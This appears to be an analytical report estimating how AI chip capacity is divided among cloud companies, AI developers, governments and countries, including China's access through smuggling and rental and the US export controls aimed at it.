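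Epoch AI therefore combines several kinds of evidence. Nvidia regularly discloses what share of its data centre revenue comes from its largest customers as a group. For most of 2025, it said that large cloud providers supplied about 50%. That group excludes Meta, which does not run a cloud business. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it put the share from hyperscalers, a group that includes Meta, at "slightly over 50%". Because only the later figure includes Meta, the two figures imply that the five companies' share fell from roughly 60% to about 53%.

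Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft. Data centres supplied 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so Microsoft's share is equal to between 21% and 22% of data centre sales. Another firm, Omdia, estimated that Microsoft bought about twice as many Nvidia AI chips in 2024 as any other hyperscaler.

The researchers used Meta's capital spending to check their estimate of its share of Nvidia's sales. If that share had stayed at its 2024 level of about 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025. That is implausible for a company expanding its AI data centres so quickly, so they raised the estimate to about 13%.

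The last step corrects for discounts. Hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less per server than smaller clouds, so they get more chips than their share of revenue suggests. If h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount, the correction is

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d).

With h at 50% and d at 10%, this is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06.

The estimate for CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, is based on the company's filings. CoreWeave had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of power at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. The researchers used the power figures and the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling to estimate that the company had 781,000 H100e in operation and about 71,000 more waiting for power. At typical rental prices, this fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that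 CoreWeave reported.

### How far off could the estimates be?

Google's lead over Microsoft looks fairly certain, because the 90% range for Google's capacity is 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e. Amazon's lead over Meta looks less certain, because the range for Meta alone is 1.87 to 2.84 million.

Past revisions indicate how uncertain these estimates are. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of total TPU capacity by 36%. In March it cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed sales figures. Reversing the TPU revision would lower Google's share of the world total from 25% to 21%, but the five companies' combined share would fall only to 69%. The combined share is more reliable than the individual ones, partly because Nvidia's disclosures cover the group and a mistake about which member bought a chip doesn't change the group's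 total.

The estimates leave out Nvidia's unsold stock, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI says Meta and Microsoft have far fewer of their own chips than Google or Amazon. Including these chips would raise the hyperscalers' share slightly.

Epoch AI also uses the term "owner" informally. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI credits its chips to SpaceX because it aims to show who controls them. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the data centre, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI credits those chips to Oracle.

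### Why one newsletter says two-thirds

Epoch AI's newsletter gives the five companies "about two-thirds" of the world's capacity, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Its data page gives 71%, up from 63%. The difference almost certainly comes from an error that Epoch AI corrected on 15 April 2026. The researchers had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", which added about a million H100e to the world total.

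The five companies' 14.25 million H100e is 67% of the inflated total of 21.2 million and 71% of the corrected total of 20.2 million. The 71% is the better figure because it uses the corrected total, though both versions show about the same rise since early 2024. The announcement of the ownership data, dated 6 April, already says "over 70%", so Epoch AI may have edited it after the correction.

### How concentrated is ownership?

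Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the owners' percentage shares. It is 10,000 if one firm owns everything and close to zero if ownership is spread over thousands of small firms. Squaring gives large owners more weight. For the seven named owners, the index is

25² + 17² + 12² + 11² + 5² + 4² + 3² = 1,229.

CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so no company in the remaining 23% should have more than about 4% of the total. The remainder can therefore add at most about 92 points (23 × 4) to the index, which puts it between about 1,230 and 1,320. The index would be about the same if eight companies of equal size owned all the chips.

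The 2023 US Merger Guidelines define a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Five hyperscalers together own 71% of AI chips, but the index for chip ownership is well below 1,800 because the largest owns only a quarter. If one company owned the whole 71%, the index would be over 5,000.

A merger authority would look at the market for renting chips, though, where the index could be quite different. Meta has a ninth of the world's capacity but hasn't been renting it out, and Google uses about half of its capacity outside its cloud business. Nobody has published how much capacity each company offers to outside customers.

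The supply of chips is much more concentrated than their ownership. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold chips equivalent to over 13 million H100s, about 65% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google's TPUs made up another 18%, Amazon's Trainium2 chips about 5%, and AMD and Huawei chips most of the rest. Nvidia's and Google's shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,550.

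### What the largest AI developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading AI developers used for research, training and inference (running finished models to answer users). The table also includes estimates for a year earlier, taken from the explorer's documentation.

| Developer | December 2024 (H100e) | December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range for 2025 | Growth |
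|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | ×4.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | ×3.8 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | ×5.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | ×4.0 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | ×3.0 |
| Total | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 | – | ×4.2 |

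If the errors are independent, the true total for 2025 is probably between about 5 and 7.5 million. The documentation lists 635,000 for SpaceXAI, which makes no practical difference to the total.

The quality of the evidence varies. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and the researchers used that figure to estimate how many chips it had. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion, gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents, which is close to the power-based estimate.

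The main source for Anthropic's capacity is a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in understating its rival's capacity, but the spending figures show no sign that it did. Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's, while its power capacity in the memo was 74% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it relies heavily on cheaper Trainium chips, which could explain the difference.

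The estimates for the labs inside Google and Meta involve the most guesswork, because neither parent company publishes how it divides its chips. For Google DeepMind, the calculation has three steps:

1. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, of which an estimated 69% was installed and running, or 3.42 million.
2. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning capacity served Google Cloud. The researchers assume that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other.
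3. DeepMind's share is therefore 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%, and 46% of 3.42 million is about 1.58 million.

The 35% and 57% are rough judgements, which is why the range for DeepMind is so wide. OpenAI's apparent lead over DeepMind is well within the margin of error.

Estimates of a developer's own use also depend on whether they count the capacity that cloud companies use to run its models for customers on their own platforms. The estimates include this capacity for Anthropic, which pays for it, but exclude it for OpenAI, which does not. Including it could raise OpenAI's figure by up to 25%.

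### Between a third and a half of the world's capacity

The five developers' share depends on how much of the world's capacity was running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running if chips begin running three months after sale, and 12 million if the delay is six months.

| Delay between sale and use | World capacity running (H100e) | Share, using the published 6.1 million | Share, adjusting Google's and Meta's labs |
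|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 million | 30% | 35% |
| Three months | 16 million | 38% | 40% |
| Six months | 12 million | 51% | 47% |

The third column exaggerates the uncertainty because it keeps the developers' use fixed. The estimates for Google's and Meta's labs already assume a delay, and if chips take longer to install, those labs have fewer running too. The last column applies the same delay to those two labs and to the world and leaves the other three developers unchanged, which narrows the range to 35% to 47%. On these figures, the five developers used slightly less than half of the running capacity even with the longest delay.

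Much of the rest goes to less visible work. Google and Meta use large AI models to choose the advertisements, posts and videos that people see. Meta had about 830,000 H100e of capacity outside its AI lab at the end of 2025, and Google used about 740,000 for internal purposes unrelated to DeepMind, together about a tenth of the capacity running worldwide. Other users include smaller AI developers, companies that run freely available models, and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics.

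### How renting works

A developer that rents chips usually reserves a fixed number for several years and pays an hourly price for each. Industry analysts say five-year contracts are typical. The cloud company buys and maintains the hardware, and the developer decides what to run on it. In August 2025, a three-year contract cost about $1.30 per hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

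In 2025, OpenAI rented computing capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Microsoft also rents chips from smaller cloud companies and offers them to its own customers, so one company can own a chip, a second rent it out and a third use it. In early 2026, CoreWeave earned 45% of its revenue from one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, and 20% from another, very likely OpenAI.

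The least understood part of the ownership data concerns "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe put together. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the roughly 3.5 million H100e of Nvidia chips that it can't assign to a named owner. Both claims can be true only if neoclouds elsewhere, or the many very small ones, own a lot of chips, because the next 15 have less than 0.85 million H100e between them.

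### SpaceX rents to its rivals

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October, and Reflection AI, a start-up, signed a deal for $150 million a month.

These prices are very high. With about 730 hours in a month, Google would pay

$920 million ÷ (110,000 × 730) = about $11.50 per chip per hour.

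That is around three times the contract price of a Blackwell chip in August 2025. Rental prices rose by only about 30% in the first months of 2026, so most of the premium probably arose because very few companies had this many chips available at short notice. Google needed more capacity even though it was probably the world's largest owner of AI capacity at the time.

At least a third of SpaceX's capacity goes to other companies. Of the 1.75 million H100e at its two Memphis sites in late November 2026, Colossus 1 accounts for 276,000, Google pays to use about 280,000, and Reflection pays to use roughly 46,000 if its rate is the same as Google's. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the AI business drove SpaceX's first profit as a public company.

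Either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their deal for Anthropic to use SpaceX's chips with 90 days' notice, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. If SpaceX took the chips back, its own lab would gain capacity and Anthropic would lose it within months, but the ownership data would not change.

The biggest customers have some choice of supplier, although Carmi Levy, an analyst quoted by Network World, argues that hyperscalers can influence prices and terms in a market that "literally has no other choice". Since late 2025, Anthropic has signed contracts with Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale as well as its older suppliers. A smaller developer has much less bargaining power. Amazon and Google are still by far Anthropic's largest suppliers, with about 11 of the 14.8 gigawatts that 龙 counts in Anthropic's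 agreements from October 2025 to September 2026.

### Is ownership becoming more concentrated?

The hyperscalers' share rose by eight percentage points in less than two years. Over a longer period, Nvidia's share of the capacity in Epoch AI's data fell from nearly 100% to 65%. This reflects growing competition among chip designers, but also incomplete early data, since the ownership data cover Google's TPUs only from 2023.

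The two trends are closely connected, because when a hyperscaler designs its own chips and keeps them, Nvidia loses market share and ownership becomes more concentrated. Google owned every TPU through 2025. TPUs grew from about 14% of the world's capacity at the end of 2024 to 18% a year later, while Google's Nvidia chips stayed at around 6%. Google's total share therefore grew by about four points in 2025, which is half of the hyperscalers' gain since early 2024.

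The five companies now contribute about 1,200 points to the index. They would have contributed around 960 in early 2024 if they had divided their 63% share in the same proportions. The true change is uncertain because evidence on Oracle's early purchases is limited and Epoch AI gives no error range for the combined share.

There are signs that the trend slowed or reversed in 2026. Nvidia said other customers led its growth in the quarter ending in January. SpaceX's share of world capacity grew from about 3% at the end of 2025 to about 4% in November 2026, assuming a world total of 42 million H100e.

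AI developers are also starting to buy chips. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce them. Broadcom planned to deliver one gigawatt of these chips in 2026. At about 1,700 watts each, including supporting equipment, that is nearly 600,000 chips, or about 1.35 million H100e. If the world's capacity reaches 54 million H100e at the end of the year, Anthropic would then own around 2.5% of it. Broadcom has since agreed to backstop a $63 billion chip deal for Anthropic, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

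Parekh's breakdown of Anthropic's draft prospectus shows how far this shift might go:

| Supplier | Planned spending (billion dollars) |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 111 |
| Amazon Web Services | 110 |
| Microsoft | 31 |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to 86 |
| Broadcom, for TPUs | More than 160 |

About half of this money goes to renting from hyperscalers and about a third to buying chips. Anthropic rented nearly all its capacity in 2025. Klein (2026) writes in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that "the labs are becoming hyperscalers", which is premature for ownership in 2026, since 2.5% is half of Oracle's share a year earlier. But if most of these purchases go ahead, the five hyperscalers' share of ownership will probably fall while the largest developers' share of use keeps growing.

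### How far can the developers' share grow?

There is stronger evidence that use is becoming more concentrated. The five developers used 22% of all capacity sold by the end of 2024 and 30% a year later. The combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from 9% to 15%. Their combined capacity grew 4.9-fold in 2025, while the world's grew threefold.

If a group's capacity grows by a factor of a each year and the world's by a factor of b, the time for the group's share to rise from s₁ to s₂ is

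t = ln(s₂ ÷ s₁) ÷ ln(a ÷ b) years.

OpenAI and Anthropic had about 18% of running capacity at the end of 2025, assuming a three-month delay. If their capacity grew fourfold a year and the total grew threefold, they would reach half in mid-2029, about three and a half years later. At 2025 growth rates, they would reach it around the start of 2028. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable AI capacity by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He also expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. Taking half of the new chips could bring their share of the total close to half but not above it, so for his forecast to hold, their share of new chips must also keep rising in 2028.

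AI 2027's earlier *Compute Forecast* projected that the largest two or three developers would each have 15–20% of capacity. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 11% of running capacity and DeepMind about 10%.

Spending in 2026 supports the same conclusion. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, and that OpenAI's spending is tripling every year. Both companies' spending is growing faster than the computing power of newly sold chips. Spending is an imperfect guide to capacity because prices change. Chips usually become about 30% more cost-effective each year, but rising rental prices in 2026 could have cancelled out that gain for anyone signing new contracts.

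Money doesn't seem to be the nearest limit on the growth of AI computing capacity. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Hutcheson draws a similar conclusion about financing from Anthropic's expansion in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*.

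The sums are still risky. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion. The company has planned more than $895 billion of spending, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. The $448 billion averages a little over $100 billion a year, so Anthropic would outgrow these commitments within a year if its spending kept quadrupling.

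The supply of chips sets a firmer limit. As long as the developers use a minority of the world's capacity, they can grow faster than chip production by taking a larger share. If the five developers started from 40% of that capacity and grew a third faster than the world total, they would use all of it by early 2029. Well before that, their growth would have to slow towards that of chip production, unless production sped up. Epoch AI estimates that keeping up fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

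The developers may also struggle to get that far because other customers have reserved much of the remaining capacity under long contracts. The developers would have to wait for those contracts to end or pay those customers to give up their chips.

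## How has capacity shifted between governments, companies and countries?

Companies are now the biggest owners and users of AI chips, but in 2019 the fastest AI supercomputer, Summit, belonged to the US government. In the dataset from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, companies' share of the combined 16-bit speed rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in March 2025. The share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%, and mixed public and private projects made up the rest.

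The leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and the leading public ones by 1.9. *AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives similar rates for each sector's total capacity, 2.7 and 1.8. Over six years, these rates would multiply the ratio of company to public capacity by between 8 and 11. The change in that ratio from 40:60 to 80:15 is eightfold, so the growth rates and the shares are consistent.

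Public institutions still lead the TOP500, which few AI companies enter, and run all five of its exascale machines. El Capitan, second on the list, was the largest known public AI supercomputer in March 2025, with 22% of the first Colossus's 16-bit speed. That is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, or 3% of Colossus 2's capacity in November 2026.

### Could missing machines explain the shift?

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and it probably covers public machines much better than company ones, because governments announce theirs. The correction for this is

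true company-to-public ratio = ratio in the dataset × (public coverage ÷ company coverage).

If the dataset included every public machine but only a tenth of company capacity, the true 2025 ratio of company to public capacity would be 800:15 instead of 80:15, and companies would own 98% of the total. So the 80% figure for companies is more likely too low than too high.

The 2019 figure is much less reliable. The same correction changes 40:60 to 400:60, which would put the company share at 87% and leave little room for a rise. Google was already using TPUs heavily in 2019, and the dataset misses nearly all of them, so the company share was probably well over 40% that year.

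Better data coverage could explain the entire rise in companies' share only if coverage of company machines had improved eightfold relative to coverage of public ones. The coverage tests can't rule this out, since most cover only recent totals, but spending makes it unlikely. Frontier and El Capitan cost about $600 million each, roughly three times as much as Summit. The first Colossus cost about $7 billion, and large companies build dozens of AI supercomputers while governments build a few.

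A separate check suggests that the public share is now far below 15%. The combined LINPACK performance of the November 2026 TOP500, including the companies' machines, equals that of about 500,000 H100s. That is 2.5% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents (H100e) sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Converting LINPACK scores into AI capacity is unreliable for some chips, but for El Capitan it gives 46,000 H100s, close to the figure from its 16-bit speed. For the public share to reach 15%, governments would need unlisted machines with about five times the capacity of the whole list.

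### China's share depends on what is counted

The United States had about 75% of the dataset's 16-bit speed in March 2025 and China about 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be major supercomputing countries, had very little. China's share appears to have risen from about 20% in 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022 before falling, but the team wasn't sure the peak was real. OceanLight supplied nearly a third of the Chinese total at the end of 2021, and the team had hesitated over whether to count its processors as AI chips. Without it, the peak would have been about 31%.

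Even the 15% figure for China's share is probably too high. According to figures from the market research firm IDC, the dataset included 20% of China's 16-bit capacity at the end of 2024. If it included only 10% of the world's capacity, China's share would be 15% × 10 ÷ 20, or 7.5%. With world coverage of 15%, it would be about 11%. Measuring in 16-bit speed also makes China's share look larger. The American total is nearly five times the Chinese one in 16-bit speed, but nearly eight times in H100 equivalents (850,000 to 110,000). The European Union has 50,000 H100 equivalents.

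Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. That figure covers chips that mainland Chinese customers bought from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, but not smuggled chips or capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates each source of capacity separately, so readers can see how the share grows as more are included.

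| Source of capacity | H100e | Running total (H100e) | Running total as share of 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 460,000 | 460,000 | 2% |
| Huawei chips | 700,000 | 1,160,000 | 6% |
| Chips from other Chinese designers | 200,000 | 1,370,000 | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000 | 1,820,000 | 9% |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 2,840,000 | 14% |

The first two rows match what Epoch AI counts, and their combined share is almost the same as Epoch AI's. The first four rows are the chips physically in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar figure from customs and production records. It finds that since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI capacity has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The figures of 5%, 10% and 14% can all be roughly right, because the first covers what Chinese companies own on paper, the second what is in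 the country, and the third what Chinese companies can use.

The 14% is the most uncertain of the three. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, or 9% to 24% of the world's capacity. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million, although two estimates this rough could agree by luck. A reader's comment under the article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI capacity at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit speed, it equals 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to the table's 1.82 million for chips inside China.

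Rented capacity is also less flexible than owned capacity. The rented chips are spread over many sites, and Chinese rules restrict sending user data abroad. These are bigger problems than communication delays, which ChinaTalk argues probably prevent Chinese companies from using rented capacity for large training runs. That argument seems doubtful because the chips in a training run exchange data mostly with each other, so their distance from the engineers hardly matters.

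### How good are Huawei's chips?

Huawei supplied about 60% of the capacity in the table's first two rows. The H100e totals count its chips at their rated speed, which Epoch AI warns may not reflect their real performance. ChinaTalk considers the quality of Huawei's hardware and software an open question. If the chips delivered only half their rated speed relative to Nvidia's, the 6% in the table would fall to 4%.

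The unit also undercounts the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China. To comply with American rules, Nvidia gave it only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is very fast. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. On some tasks, an H20 runs finished models about as well as an H100. Counting each H20 as one H100 would more than double the capacity in the first two rows. China is therefore probably better placed to answer users' questions than to train new models.

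Huawei is not catching up with Nvidia in the amount of AI capacity it produces. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in early November 2026.

### Counting smuggled chips

Smuggling estimates rely on court cases and journalism. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100e. It reduces this figure for false or failed cases, then scales it up on the assumption that investigators detect around a quarter of the trade. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the chips each one sells and adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. The two methods gave medians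 of 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, and the combined estimate is 660,000.

The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Two alleged schemes, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of the capacity in the known cases, so a single new case can change the estimate. News of the Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

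*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a higher figure, based on data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. Assuming that includes power for supporting equipment, it corresponds to about 1.1 million H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1.8 million if they are B200s. The figure may include chips from 2026, which would partly explain why it is higher. Either number would make smuggling one of China's main sources of AI capacity.

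### How US export controls have changed

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rule set limits on both arithmetic speed and network speed, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower networking and almost the same arithmetic. A second rule restricted those versions in October 2023, and Nvidia then developed the H20 for China. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to export the H20 too. It relaxed this restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

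In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security eased export controls on the H200, a more capable chip than the H20. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications. The rule limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States.

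That cap has hardly mattered so far. In July a senior US official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company may buy up to about 100,000 H200s but must keep most of them outside mainland China.

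Until recently, the export controls mostly did not restrict renting, so Chinese companies could legally use chips in other countries that they could not import. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences to buy advanced chips (Quartz, 2026), but this still did not cover renting chips that someone else owned. By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggling and foreign rental together supplied about half of the computing capacity available to Chinese companies.

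A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets rental directly. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" capacity to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that already provide such capacity have 90 days to get a licence.

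BIS measures a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold of 12 million is low, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. If BIS enforces the rule and grants few licences, Chinese companies could lose much of the roughly one million H100e they rent. They could spread their work over many small, unconnected sites, but that would be much less useful for training.

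### New sites in Asia and the Gulf

Much of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk highlights a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, and projects by Tencent and Alibaba. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. BIS considers these countries a higher risk for diversion to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trade records support the concern about Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

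Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are building sites with American approval. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. That is about 88,000 H100e per company, or 0.4% of the world total. G42 and OpenAI announced a much larger, one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. That would be enough to power about 240,000 H100e if the site were as efficient as the largest American ones.

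These projects could move a noticeable share of capacity out of the United States while leaving the country in control of it. American companies will use much of the Abu Dhabi site, and the US government can block further chip exports. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* makes the same point about state-backed projects in France and Britain, most of which are small compared with the leading American systems. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

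### Have universities lost access?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* argues that private ownership leaves academic researchers with less access to the best hardware and so weakens independent scrutiny of AI. It cites a finding that academic institutions' share of large machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Researchers can rent chips, but 4,000 H100s would cost about $11 million for three months at the August 2025 contract price of $1.30 per chip-hour, and that price requires a three-year commitment. Universities and governments that rent also depend on a few suppliers for price and availability.

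Ownership of machines explains only part of the decline in academic AI models. Frontier, a public supercomputer, was still the largest machine in the dataset in June 2023, after companies had taken over the development of leading language models. But public supercomputers mostly served simulation, and companies could pay for large engineering teams and months of uninterrupted computing. Researchers can also do much of their scrutiny of models with only a finished model and a modest number of chips.

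Governments have responded with public computing programmes, though their sizes are modest.

- **United States.** Besides the Department of Energy's nine planned systems, there is the National AI Research Resource, a programme that has lent researchers computing time since January 2024. A federal task force had proposed $2.6 billion for it over six years.
- **European Union.** In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each.

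The task force's proposal comes to $433 million a year, about what Anthropic spent on computing every four days in the third quarter of 2026. A gigafactory with 100,000 B200s would have the computing capacity of about 250,000 H100s, a sixth of Colossus 2's. That would be a big improvement for European researchers, but it would not let them match the largest companies.

Falling costs may help them more. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, or by a factor of 2.8 a year. Chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the cost of reaching that performance falls by a factor of about 3.7 a year. If both trends continue, a laboratory with a hundredth of a company's budget could match the company's performance about three and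 a half years later. That delay is acceptable for many kinds of research, but not for studying the newest models before millions of people use them.

### Does concentration make AI easier to regulate?

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing hardware gives governments an unusually practical way to regulate AI. Large data centres are hard to hide, chips can be counted and withheld, and only a few companies make them. Data and algorithms lack these advantages because anyone can copy them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites this work when it suggests that governments require companies to report their largest AI supercomputers and total capacity.

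Concentrated ownership would make such a reporting requirement fairly easy to administer. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX owned about 77% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, so reports from these seven companies would cover most of it. But regulators would also need to know who rents capacity from them. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed rules could harm privacy and concentrate power further.

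Chip export controls are the largest test so far of whether governments can limit access to computing capacity, and the results are mixed. The controls have kept China's share of chip ownership low and made its chips more expensive, with smuggled ones selling for up to twice the original price. But hundreds of thousands of chips still reached China, even though one company designs nearly all of them. A government would find it easier to limit a few very large training runs, because losing track of 2,000 chips would matter much less.

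Regulators' advantage shrinks as training costs fall. Only a few companies can train today's strongest models, but in three and a half years a rule covering models that strong would have to apply to anyone with a hundredth of those companies' budgets. The same trend helps universities catch up, but it makes regulation harder unless regulators care only about the newest models.

Regulators also rely on the companies they regulate for information. Megaspeed is suspected of having missing chips because it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia itself had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves Chinese customers, and none gave a figure.

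Political priorities can delay action even when officials have the information. BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

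## What can forecasters infer from these trends?

Governments and companies plan years ahead for computing capacity that nobody has built yet, and the easiest way to estimate it is to extend a past trend. For the TOP500 leader, the next big milestone is a zettaflop, or 10^21 flop/s, on LINPACK. That is 455 times LineShine's 2.198 exaflops, which takes 8.8 doublings, so

years to a zettaflop = 8.8 × doubling time in years.

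| Period that sets the growth rate | Doubling time | Years from November 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2000 – Nov 2012 | 1.0 years | 9 | 2035 |
| Nov 2000 – Nov 2026 | 1.4 years | 12 | 2039 |
| Nov 2012 – Nov 2026 | 2.0 years | 18 | 2044 |
| Nov 2021 – Nov 2026 | 2.2 years | 19 | 2045 |
| June 2022 – Nov 2026 | 4.4 years | 39 | 2065 |

The earliest date assumes a return to a growth rate that ended more than a decade ago. The latest date relies on a single doubling, and it would be 20 years sooner if the count started one list earlier. About 18 years is the most defensible estimate, but it could easily be wrong by five years or more.

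Electricity probably wouldn't prevent it. If power draw and efficiency keep growing as they have since Titan, the 2044 machine would draw about 340 megawatts, roughly a quarter of what the computers at Colossus 2 can draw today. A zettaflop machine in 2035 would need about 2.5 gigawatts on the same efficiency trend, so a government would build one only if it were a very high priority.

### How earlier forecasts fared

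Such forecasts have often been too early. Exascale arrived seven years later than DARPA had hoped. In 2021 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, gave 2027 as the date for zettascale. Meeting that date on LINPACK would now require 455-fold growth in about a year.

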